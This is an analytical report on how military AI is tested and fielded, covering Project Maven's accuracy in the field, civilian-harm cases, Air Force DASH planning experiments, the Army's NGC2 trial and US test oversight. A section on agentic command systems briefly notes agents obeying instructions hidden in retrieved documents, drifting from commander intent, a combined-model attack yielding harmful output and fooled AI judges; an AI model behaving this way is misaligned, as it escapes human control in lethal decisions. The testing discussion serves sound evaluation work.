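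The team then sent someone who understood drone analysts' work and could help them adjust the display. For example, a solid blob over a person might hide a shoulder-carried weapon that a box would leave visible. During a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen, which won over some of the sceptics. But more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at that stage, so analysts who checked them all would have spent most of that effort on false alarms.

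### About 80 per cent right, or more than half wrong

The public account at the time was much more favourable. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time a few days into the trials, and around 80 per cent just over a week into the deployment, after several updates. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from military intelligence users.

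The two accounts may describe the same deployment, although they place it on different continents. In 2017, Government Executive put the trials in the Middle East and counted six refinements in about eight days. In May 2018, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, said the first algorithm had gone to Africa Command, where staff retrained it six times in five days, according to C4ISRNET and Defense Daily. The matching number of updates suggests a single deployment, as does the 2017 article's statement that the training video came from the Middle East and differed from what the drones filmed in the new region.

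Both accuracy figures could be true even for one deployment, because they may measure different things. Suppose 100 people and vehicles appear in the video. The algorithm labels 80 of them correctly, but it also labels 90 rocks and bushes as people or vehicles. It has identified 80 per cent of the real objects, but 90 of its 170 detections, or 53 per cent, are wrong. The programme could quote the first figure while the analysts complained about the second. The 2017 article does not report the number of objects or the scoring method.

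The 80 per cent also came after repeated adjustment to one place, so it did not show how well the algorithm would perform at the next base. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, said that the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals, and that the first five days of a deployment were therefore important for refining the algorithm. Retraining in the field has the advantage that the training data come from the place of use.

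An article from the Modern War Institute reports that early detections were only around 50 per cent accurate and that the software had trouble telling men, women and children apart. General Richard Clarke, who co-wrote the article, supported Maven and headed US Special Operations Command, its first customer. He had little reason to understate the results, which makes the low figure more believable. Nobody has published a laboratory score for these first algorithms, so the gap between laboratory and field is unknown.

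### New terrain and a comparison with people

Maven improved, but did badly again when it was used in new places. Models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms had trouble with snow and could not distinguish working tanks from those with their turrets blown off. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The scores began to recover after the US collected satellite images of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had companies retrain the algorithms. But the retraining took time, and a defender most needs to find tanks in the first days of an invasion.

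In 2024, Bloomberg reported Pentagon data showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) gives what is probably the same figure for desert terrain where the weather changes the landscape abruptly.

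| Time and place | Maven's result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First days of use, December 2017 | About 60% of objects correct | Government Executive |
| Just over a week into use | About 80% of objects correct | Government Executive |
| First special operations units | About 50% of detections correct | Modern War Institute |
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
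| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Army test described in October 2021 | 44% precision | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Bloomberg report, 2024 | About 60%; under 30% in bad conditions | Military Times |

The tasks, sensors and measures in the table differ, so its figures do not show a trend. The safest comparison is between Afghanistan and the Philippines, since one source gives both figures for the same models. The human scores from 2021 and 2024, 85 and 84 per cent, are so close that both may come from the same kind of test. If so, Maven's rise from 44 to 60 per cent was real progress, but no published account describes either test well enough to confirm this. Manson says that Maven's team had long struggled to judge the algorithms because it had no baseline for human performance.

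Software that scores 60 against 84 can still be useful if analysts can check its suggestions quickly, as they did in the Army's 2021 test. But long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of the 700 square kilometres in the Army's test would produce 7,000 incorrect detections. AFCEA reported that in 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill of the XVIII Airborne Corps gave a "C" to the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that displays these detections.

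The public figures from the 2026 campaign against Iran count targets struck. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces, using the Maven Smart System, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. These totals do not show how many of the targets were what the planners believed them to be.

### How correction in service works

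To correct an algorithm's mistakes, a force first has to log the images, the algorithm's outputs, its confidence and the software version, or engineers cannot reconstruct what went wrong. Maven's team found that the US Navy's P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission, which destroyed data the team needed.

Users then mark the errors they notice. If the software mistook a palm tree for a person, the analyst could press a "train AI" button on Maven's display to save the frames before and after the mistake. Staff outside the war zone relabelled them, the developer retrained the algorithm, and the team sent it back to the field. Floyd said the cycle could take a day or less. Larger collections moved much more slowly. Engineers posted hard drives to units and had them returned to Florida, where staff copied, sorted and labelled the contents by hand. Fifty or more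 drives were in circulation at any time.

A button of this kind collects false alarms but few misses, because users seldom notice misses. Retraining on false alarms alone may make the algorithm raise fewer alarms and miss more real targets. Users' confirmations are also a risky source of labels. The careful operator in the earlier example, who confirms 80 per cent of correct alarms and rejects 90 per cent of false ones, would confirm 72 real targets and about 500 false alarms. If developers treated every confirmation as correct, seven in eight of their new "target" labels would be wrong.

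A force also needs to monitor for drift in the data or in the algorithm's performance. The easiest method compares recent images with the training images, for instance in brightness or sharpness. Another tracks the number of alarms and their average confidence. Neither requires correct labels, but both can miss a serious loss of recall when targets are rare.

The reconnaissance unit's detector shows why. On 100,000 images it raised 5,085 alarms, of which 90 were correct and 4,995 false. If the enemy changed its camouflage and halved the detector's recall to 45 per cent, the total would fall to 5,040. Such a total typically varies by about 70 by chance, so nobody watching the number of alarms would notice. One way to measure recall is to search a sample of the images in which the detector found nothing. But about one in 9,500 of those images would contain a missed target before the change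 and about one in 1,700 after it, so a check of a few hundred would probably find none in either case. It is easier to park vehicles in known places and count how many the detector finds, though those vehicles may not resemble the enemy's.

A retrained model should be tested again before release, both on the old tests and on footage from the new location that was not used in training. Six retrainings in five days leave an average of 20 hours for each version, including labelling, and the published accounts of Maven's first deployment contain no mention of independent tests between versions. A force can limit the harm from a faulty update by trying the new version at one site first and keeping the old version ready to restore.

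Sometimes replacing an algorithm is better than retraining it. Probasco describes how a contractor brought new companies into Maven and dropped others, and the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. Floyd expected to need different algorithms for different regions. Newer tools may make retraining faster. Striveworks (2026), a software company, announced that it had retrained models for several Navy vessels within hours as conditions at sea changed. It also said the models had stayed accurate but gave no figures.

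### When nobody learns the truth

All of this depends on somebody finding out what was really in the picture, which can be very hard after a strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

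Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error was in judging that vehicle to be a threat, and a score that counts only detected vehicles would not reflect that error. If the military's records list the dead as enemies, engineers who train future software on those records will teach it the same mistake.

Official records from Somalia may contain such errors. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties there in 2018 and considered two credible. The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be classifying all military-aged men killed in airstrikes as combatants. If so, it would record a strike that killed a military-aged farmer as a success.

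Engineers may not learn of an error even when the military admits it. In February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official said that computer vision had helped to identify threats. The military later admitted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that there was no indication that AI was used in that strike, then said that the military had "no way of knowing". Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

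In the 2026 war, a correction existed but did not reach the people who needed it. On 28 February a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. The site had once been part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relaying a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, states that an analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

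In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), sources blame the people who maintain target lists and say the military mainly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. A later Bloomberg report, relayed by Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, gives the software a larger role, saying that some staff had relied on the Maven Smart System to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. The two accounts are compatible, since people can trust software to do a check that its maker never promised. The strike shows how overreliance on a system can remove a human check, but it is not evidence of poor image recognition.

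After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said the function had already found some anomalies. This correction after fielding may prevent other deaths, but a test with deliberately outdated records could have exposed the need for it beforehand.

The Pentagon has reduced its ability to learn from such cases. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut staff at its centre for preventing civilian casualties and scrapped a database of harm records. US Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties went from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times.

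### Is waiting safer?

The best argument for fielding early is that developers cannot imagine every condition of a war. Maven's first algorithms had learned from thousands of hours of real battlefield video, but the new region still differed from that footage. Fielding early also gives operators the practice they need to learn what the software can and cannot do, and gives developers feedback sooner. Operators' complaints led Maven's team to replace a poor interface.

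Waiting can also lead to deaths if the existing method kills people by mistake. In July 2016 US special operations forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, Syria, and reported 85 fighters killed. They had hit houses, according to the New York Times investigation reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. A member of Maven's team later claimed that deploying AI earlier would have saved them.

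These cases show that people make terrible errors, but they don't show whether algorithms would make fewer. The most direct comparison comes from a planned drone strike during which a shepherd walked into view. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice the man, while Maven, given the same video afterwards, detected him in less than a second. The result is valuable, but it comes from a single recording, chosen because it contained a shepherd. The account also does not include the number of false detections Maven produced at the same setting.

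Shabibi argues that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in civilian deaths mentioned in the article's title does not show that Maven increased harm either, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time as the software. To separate these effects, the military would need to record which strikes used AI and investigate their results in the same way as those of other strikes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a person or a machine.

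The people who benefit from early fielding also rarely bear its risks. The programme gets data, and its country's soldiers may get better software, while an error may kill a Somali or Syrian civilian who had no say in the decision. Choosing Somalia partly because a failure there would cause little fuss strengthens this objection.

The need for operational data does not by itself justify acting on an unproven algorithm's answers. A force can record real missions and run the software alongside its existing method without letting the software's alarms influence a strike. It can also collect data before a war. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels, and its software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy at sea is still disappointing, partly because spray can obscure a boat's only camera, but engineers can work on that in peacetime.

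### Advice and force

How much proof an algorithm needs before fielding depends on what happens after it raises an alarm. If it only suggests where an analyst might look, its mistakes do little harm as long as the analyst still searches as before. Floyd described Maven as an assistant to analysts, not a replacement. Users could set its confidence threshold at 80 per cent to see only likely objects, or at 20 per cent to catch things they might otherwise overlook.

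Advice can come close to triggering force even when a person makes the final decision. A reviewer without the time or separate information to question a suggestion adds little protection. At Barisha, a detection led to an attack during a fast-moving raid. An officer who used Maven for targeting described approving its conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." One thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on them at once, so each target may have been reviewed for much longer than that, but Zee News reports that Maven helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes.

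Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to Military Times leave the final strike decision to an operator. One of them, Ihor Matviyuk, said automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it was better suited to large offensives against targets in the open.

Algorithms developed under Maven are now also used in weapons. *Point, click, destroy* names two, a loitering munition called Goalkeeper and an explosive-laden jet ski called Whiplash, both of which could find and attack targets on their own. Learning through use is hardest to justify for such weapons, because nobody can correct a false alarm before the explosion, and the record of the mistake is destroyed with the weapon unless it has transmitted its video.

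## Is the gap different for language models that advise commanders?

Maven's algorithms label what is in a picture, and someone could in principle go to the place and check. Some newer military software proposes what to do next. Much of it uses language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write text, including plans. A commander might ask one for three ways to stop an armoured column before it reaches a river.

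This makes testing harder. An image detector receives pictures from a known camera, but a planning system receives requests in any wording, along with reports, maps and spreadsheets of every kind. Two good plans for stopping the column may also have nothing in common, so testers cannot just count hits and misses. They need experienced officers to judge whether each plan would work. The planning system can also produce a different plan each time it is asked the same question, whereas a detector normally gives the same answer for the same picture.

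Many planning systems are agents, meaning that the language model carries out several steps by itself. (The programs that flew in DARPA's dogfights are also called agents, but planning agents work with text.) An agent may search a database, run a fuel calculator, keep notes for later and pass part of the work to other agents. Its notes can change its behaviour even if nobody changes the software. Companies also release new models often, and the Pentagon wants them in use within 30 days. If a trial takes two months to run and analyse, the force may have replaced the model before it gets the results.

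Testers could still measure the gap, for example by subtracting the share of workable plans in the field from the share in the laboratory, with the same officers judging both. There appears to be no public case of this. The US Air Force has published some laboratory scores, and the US Army has held a large field trial without publishing a comparable score.

### Three experiments in Las Vegas

In 2025 the Air Force held three short experiments called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, company programmers and a military team wrote software for a single step in the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then tried the software in simulated combat. The organisers told Osborn (2026) that the work involved language models and agents but also much ordinary programming, so the results do not test language models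 alone.

Most of the figures below come from official accounts: MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. Major General Robert Claude gave the DASH-2 times in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

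| | DASH-1, April | DASH-2, July | DASH-3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable | Choose the best available weapon system for a target | Write full courses of action |
| Developers | 4 company teams, 1 military | 6 company teams, 1 military | 6 company teams, 1 military |
| Comparison | Battle managers without the tools, in an earlier scenario | Human-only teams | US, Canadian and British personnel planning by hand |
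| Speed | Decisions seven times faster | About 8 seconds against 16 minutes | Under a minute against about 19 minutes |
| Options | Three times as many valid ones | 10 against 3 | Not published |
| Quality | Machine errors "on par" with human ones | Accuracy "on par"; one tool's options 70% valid | Best tool's options 97% viable; people's 48% |

In DASH-1, the battle managers always worked without the tools first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though it is unlikely to make people seven times faster.

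The number of options is a poor measure of success. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30 per cent were invalid, as with the tool that scored 70 per cent, an officer would have to weed out about 90 bad options per problem. Checking all 6,000 at one a minute would take 100 hours.

The machines scored higher than the human planners in DASH-3, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed many caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received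 the same 20 or so pages of background, and people forgot some of it. But the company behind the 97 per cent score had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Nobody has time to do that in a war, when reports arrive late and contradict one another.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind either percentage, so outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13 and each had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, only 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors.

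### Why the first two experiments differed on errors

After DASH-1, the Air Force reported that machines made no more mistakes than people. After DASH-2, Claude said that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example, a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloud and bad weather. Such a plan can look sensible because the weapon exists and suits the target. To catch the mistake, an officer has to know how the weapon finds its target and check the forecast.

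Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. That cannot fully explain the difference, because DASH-1 also lasted two weeks and its organisers spoke of only a week's worth of coding. The task is a more likely cause, because choosing a weapon means considering the weather, sensor, distance and target together, and a programmer in a hurry can easily leave one out.

The difference may also be smaller than it sounds. The official account of DASH-2 also describes accuracy as on par with people, but that can be a low standard: in the later DASH-3, more than half of the human plans were not viable. The same account says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the valid share of its output from 70 to more than 90 per cent, though the developers would still have to confirm this on new problems.

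### Combined tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three steps in a larger experiment called MASH. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), each simulation used three tools from different developers, with the output of one feeding the next. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said the team could now finish five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, and neither DefenseScoop nor the official account gives the share of viable plans.

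Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that the plans increased in number and quality in the second week. By then the developers, who sat directly behind the operators, had changed the software in response to their comments. The operators had also gained a week of practice, so the improvement cannot be credited to the software alone.

Another DASH followed in July. Crews worked with and without the companies' tools, and the rules on when they could use force changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying the problems had "no perfect answer". This makes them more like real command decisions but harder to score. The published accounts contain no error rates. The same article notes that the experiment again ran on unclassified systems. Tools that move to classified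 networks will have to handle real performance data, which DASH has so far replaced with approximations.

### Desert heat at Fort Irwin

In July 2026 the US Army's 4th Infantry Division used the Army's new command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), for ten days at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. NGC2 combines radios, computers, a shared data store, and applications, some of which use AI. It replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace. Terrill (2026), in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*, reports about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies. The division fought an opposing force, and according to DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, computers simulated neighbouring divisions and more enemies. The simulation put more traffic on the network than the troops on the ground could have produced.

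Temperatures reached about 43°C, and equipment overheated. Soldiers laid wet shirts on Starlink satellite terminals to cool them, according to GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish article that draws on the Wall Street Journal and other American outlets. Hills and electromagnetic interference cut the links to drones, and some devices ran for less time than their makers had stated. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, admitted that not everything had worked perfectly but saw a significant improvement over earlier tests.

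Broken communication links matter for a language model because its advice depends on the reports it receives. If a battalion's reported position is two hours old, the model may write a fluent plan based on the wrong location. None of the DASH accounts mentions a test of this, although testers could easily run one by withholding or delaying some of the data.

The Fort Irwin trial provided good evidence about heat, batteries and radio links, but the Army's public accounts contain almost none about the quality of the AI's advice or of the plans. An officer quoted in DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* said the trial would evaluate how quickly data moved and how that helped commanders coordinate. The Army has not published those measurements or a comparison with the old system.

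The version of NGC2 that later units use will differ from the one at Fort Irwin. In March, Ellis said that companies were "fixing the code in almost real time" (DVIDS, *Two Divisions team on NGC2 transformation*, 2026). On 29 July, as the trial ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to other units, while Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" (DVIDS, *Army leaders*, 2026). By September, III Armored Corps was receiving a basic version (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). In October, the Army hired nine companies to build more applications for NGC2, at a cost of $93.6 million (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

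### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examine how far existing tests can support a decision to field AI agents. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind these practices. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

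| What the tests assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try an example of each | It invents new sequences of actions, and two that look alike can have very different consequences |
| Testers know in advance what inputs will arrive | It chooses its own sources, and may obey instructions hidden in a document it retrieves |
| The connected tools and databases stay the same | It can gain new tools and helper agents after the test |
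| Repeated trials are independent results of one stable process | Each step affects the next, so small early differences grow |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities, and a misreading of the commander's intent can look like a sensible response to news |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Its helpers exchange free text that no tester specified |
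| A person understands the system and has time to stop it | It produces recommendations faster than people can examine them |

Two orders to move a unit illustrate the first row. One moves a repair company between support areas, and the other removes the unit guarding the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both as "reassign a unit" could try only the first and leave the dangerous one untested.

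Richard and colleagues conclude that tests cannot support a broad claim such as "the system plans reliably". They propose ten narrower claims that tests might support as methods mature. The first three are that the force states one role and setting for the system, that testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps that led to it, and that software checks firm rules before any serious action. The next three are that testers can distinguish a real shift in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause, and correct a false belief in time and everywhere it occurs. The last four apply to teams of agents and are that testers can confirm results for the whole team, observe messages between agents, trace errors to their source, and detect behaviour that appears only when agents work together. The study does not assess human supervision, which would require experiments with people and would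 have to account for operators who trust the software too much.

Richard and colleagues based their argument on reading about tests and agents, and ran no agent themselves. They acknowledge that many of the methods they recommend are untried in military command and that classified programmes may already have filled some gaps. Their paper gives good reasons to doubt old test results, but it cannot show how often those results would mislead a commander.

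A force could also avoid some of the problems by giving up features. If it wipes the memory after each session, fixes the list of tools and uses a single agent, several of the old assumptions hold much better. But an officer coming on duty can then no longer use what the system learned on the previous shift.

### One plan from three agents

One of the study's scenarios is a planning system for an operational headquarters. A coordinating agent divides the work among three others, which plan strikes, supplies and reconnaissance. It then combines their plans. Suppose the headquarters wants to destroy air-defence launchers near a river. The strike agent schedules an artillery battalion to fire from the east bank at 05:00. The reconnaissance agent schedules a drone to look for the launchers at 06:00. The supply agent sends shells to the west bank, where the battalion was yesterday.

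An expert who marked each part separately could pass all three. Together they fail, because the guns would fire an hour before the drone looks for the targets, and their shells would be on the wrong side of the river. Staff officers planning by hand might have noticed these problems when they talked to one another. Even if every part scores well, the parts therefore have to be tested together before anyone makes claims about the system. Safety also has to be tested on the combined system. In a 2024 experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of harmful requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got harmful results 43 per cent of the time.

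If each agent has to state its times and places in a fixed format, an ordinary program can reject any plan that puts one battalion in two places at once. This is one of the firm rules the study recommends. Such a check would catch the shells on the wrong bank, but it would not catch a foolish choice of target.

Testers also need to run the same problem many times from the same saved memory, because two headquarters with identical information could receive different plans without either having made a mistake. As with the drone's passes, 20 runs would leave a wide margin of error, and the result would apply only to that problem.

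A memory test could come next, in which testers tell the system on the first day that a bridge is intact and on the third that it has collapsed. They then count how many new plans still send trucks across it and measure how long the correction takes to reach every agent. The coordinating agent may have the new fact while the supply agent still relies on an old summary. A rule that requires new tests only after a software update would not trigger this test, because the software has not changed.

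Someone still has to judge hundreds of plans. A second language model can judge them cheaply, but it may be unreliable. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They consider these judges better suited to sorting results than to certifying a system. Officers could mark a random sample of the plans themselves to see how often the judge is wrong.

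### Would military benchmarks help?

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets different teams compare their models. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that armed forces need their own benchmarks. It counts 8,208 benchmark studies of language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. About 2 per cent of the 2025 studies concern defence, which would be about 160, and most of those deal with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. Well-known general benchmarks use fixed questions with clear answers, while a staff officer has to work with incomplete reports and an enemy who is trying to deceive.

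CSIS proposes testing a model like a junior staff officer, on whether it understands the commander's intent and copes with ambiguity. It recommends realistic simulations, a common collection of tests, and "uplift studies", which compare people doing the same task with and without AI. DASH already resembles an uplift study. A common collection of tests would let every new model attempt the same problems and let outsiders compare the results, which DASH does not.

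The case for benchmarks is strong, but CSIS is also proposing to build them, and its count comes from a simple search of public papers that would not find classified tests. Benchmarks also have limits that more funding will not remove. Even an excellent one measures performance only in the laboratory. Publishing the problems lets developers train on them, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from checking whether they are realistic. Experts will also disagree about which plans are good, so a benchmark should report how often its markers agree.

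### What to repeat after a model update

A new language model affects some parts of a demonstration much more than others. The five stages of the drone trial have rough equivalents for a planning system.

| Stage | For a planning system | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Saved problems from past exercises | Repeat in full, with several runs of each problem |
| Real hardware | The unit's own computers and network, with late or missing reports | Keep the results on heat and radio links; repeat the tests of speed and missing data |
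| Range trial | Planning problems with planted errors and false reports | Repeat in full |
| Troop exercise | Ordinary staffs, with and without the system, against an opposing force | Keep the results without the system; repeat at least a small version with it |
| Limited use | Plans made beside the staff's own, which nobody carries out | Start again, with the old model ready to return |

Some findings from a demonstration still apply after a headquarters changes its language model. A satellite terminal that overheats will do so with any model, and the score of a staff working without a model remains useful as long as the problems and the markers stay the same. The share of workable plans does not carry over, because a new model can be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one never made. Officers who have learned to check the weather in every plan may then miss an error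 about fuel.

Most of the repetition is practical. As with the drone, 59 successes without a failure would support a claim of 95 per cent reliability, provided that the 59 planning problems are all different. If an officer needs ten minutes to mark each plan, marking one run of the set takes about ten hours. Five runs would take about 50 hours, which a small team could finish within a week. The testers would also have to replace some of the problems regularly to prevent the model from being tuned to them.

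A system with memory needs retesting even when nobody has installed an update. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed, and occasionally giving it a sample of the live system's requests. If the two systems' answers differ by more than the frozen copy's answers vary between repeated runs, the old test results probably no longer apply. The same researchers also cite medical devices, whose makers can agree in advance with the American regulator on a limited range of changes. A headquarters could likewise list in advance which changes require retesting only on the saved problems and which require tests with soldiers.

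A large exercise is the hardest part of testing to repeat. If suppliers replace their models every month and an exercise takes four months to arrange, the newest model at any given time will not have advised a staff against a live opponent. Until a model has done so, a headquarters could use it for drafts that officers have time to check, and keep an older, tested model for plans that lead to strikes.

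## Who decides that a system is ready, and on what evidence?

Suppose a drone's target-recognition software has done well at Yuma, soldiers like it and a general wants it in every brigade by spring. In the United States, the official in charge of the purchase normally decides whether to go ahead. Testers advise that official, but only some programmes require the official to wait for their results.

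### Who can stop a purchase in the United States

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, in 1983. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces the decision to scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. DOT&E's director reports to both the secretary and Congress.

The office has the most power over major programmes. By law, these may not go beyond low-rate production until they have completed an operational test, and the director has to approve the test plan. Afterwards the director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether the results show that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director can't veto the purchase, so the department may buy a weapon despite a bad report. However, Congress also receives the report and can withhold the money.

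Much military AI never becomes a major programme. Some of it goes through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and fielding that should take no more than five years. Military Times reports that this route is outside DOT&E's formal mandate, although the office can choose to oversee such projects. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. Its action officers, who assess individual programmes, told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they worried the armed services could use the route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes this concern but does not name a programme that avoided tests this way.

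The fast route does not always deliver quickly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes had entered the route with immature technology, and that some were ending without producing anything troops could use.

A contest can also lead directly to a purchase. In September 2026 the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of its second "Gauntlet", according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). As with Germany's surveillance contest, winning shows only that a drone was better than its rivals, and it may still not be good enough for war.

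### Weapons that select their own targets

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, sets extra requirements for autonomous weapons. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

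*Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Carahsoft, 2025) quotes the directive as calling for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic developmental and operational tests. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. It must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

Senior officials also have to review the weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt, as DoD ManTech summarises. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for either research or acquisition must all approve it each time. In an urgent case the deputy secretary can waive this review, but not the legal review. The directive sets no minimum hit rate or number of trials, so the reviewers have to judge how much evidence is enough.

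Whether a weapon needs this review can depend on how people use it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although an operator still approves each attack. If a force later let such a drone attack without approval, the drone's earlier hit rate would no longer be good evidence, because the operator may have rejected some of its mistakes. Just Security also finds it unclear how the directive classifies AI agents that plan strikes but don't fire weapons.

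In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended in early September, but no revised text appears to be public.

### A smaller test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to stop work that the law did not require. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended all contractor support within a week. Hegseth called the discarded work redundant and said it slowed weapons deliveries. Military Times reported an expected saving of more than $300 million a year. In August 2026, members of Congress were still asking for the analysis behind that figure.

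A GAO table lists 89 authorised civilian posts at DOT&E in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Fewer people left than the drop suggests, because only 82 civilians worked there before the order. The cyber programme was back to nine of its ten posts, but air warfare had six of 14 and land warfare five of 19. DOT&E also closed its emerging technologies directorate, and its staff reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming.

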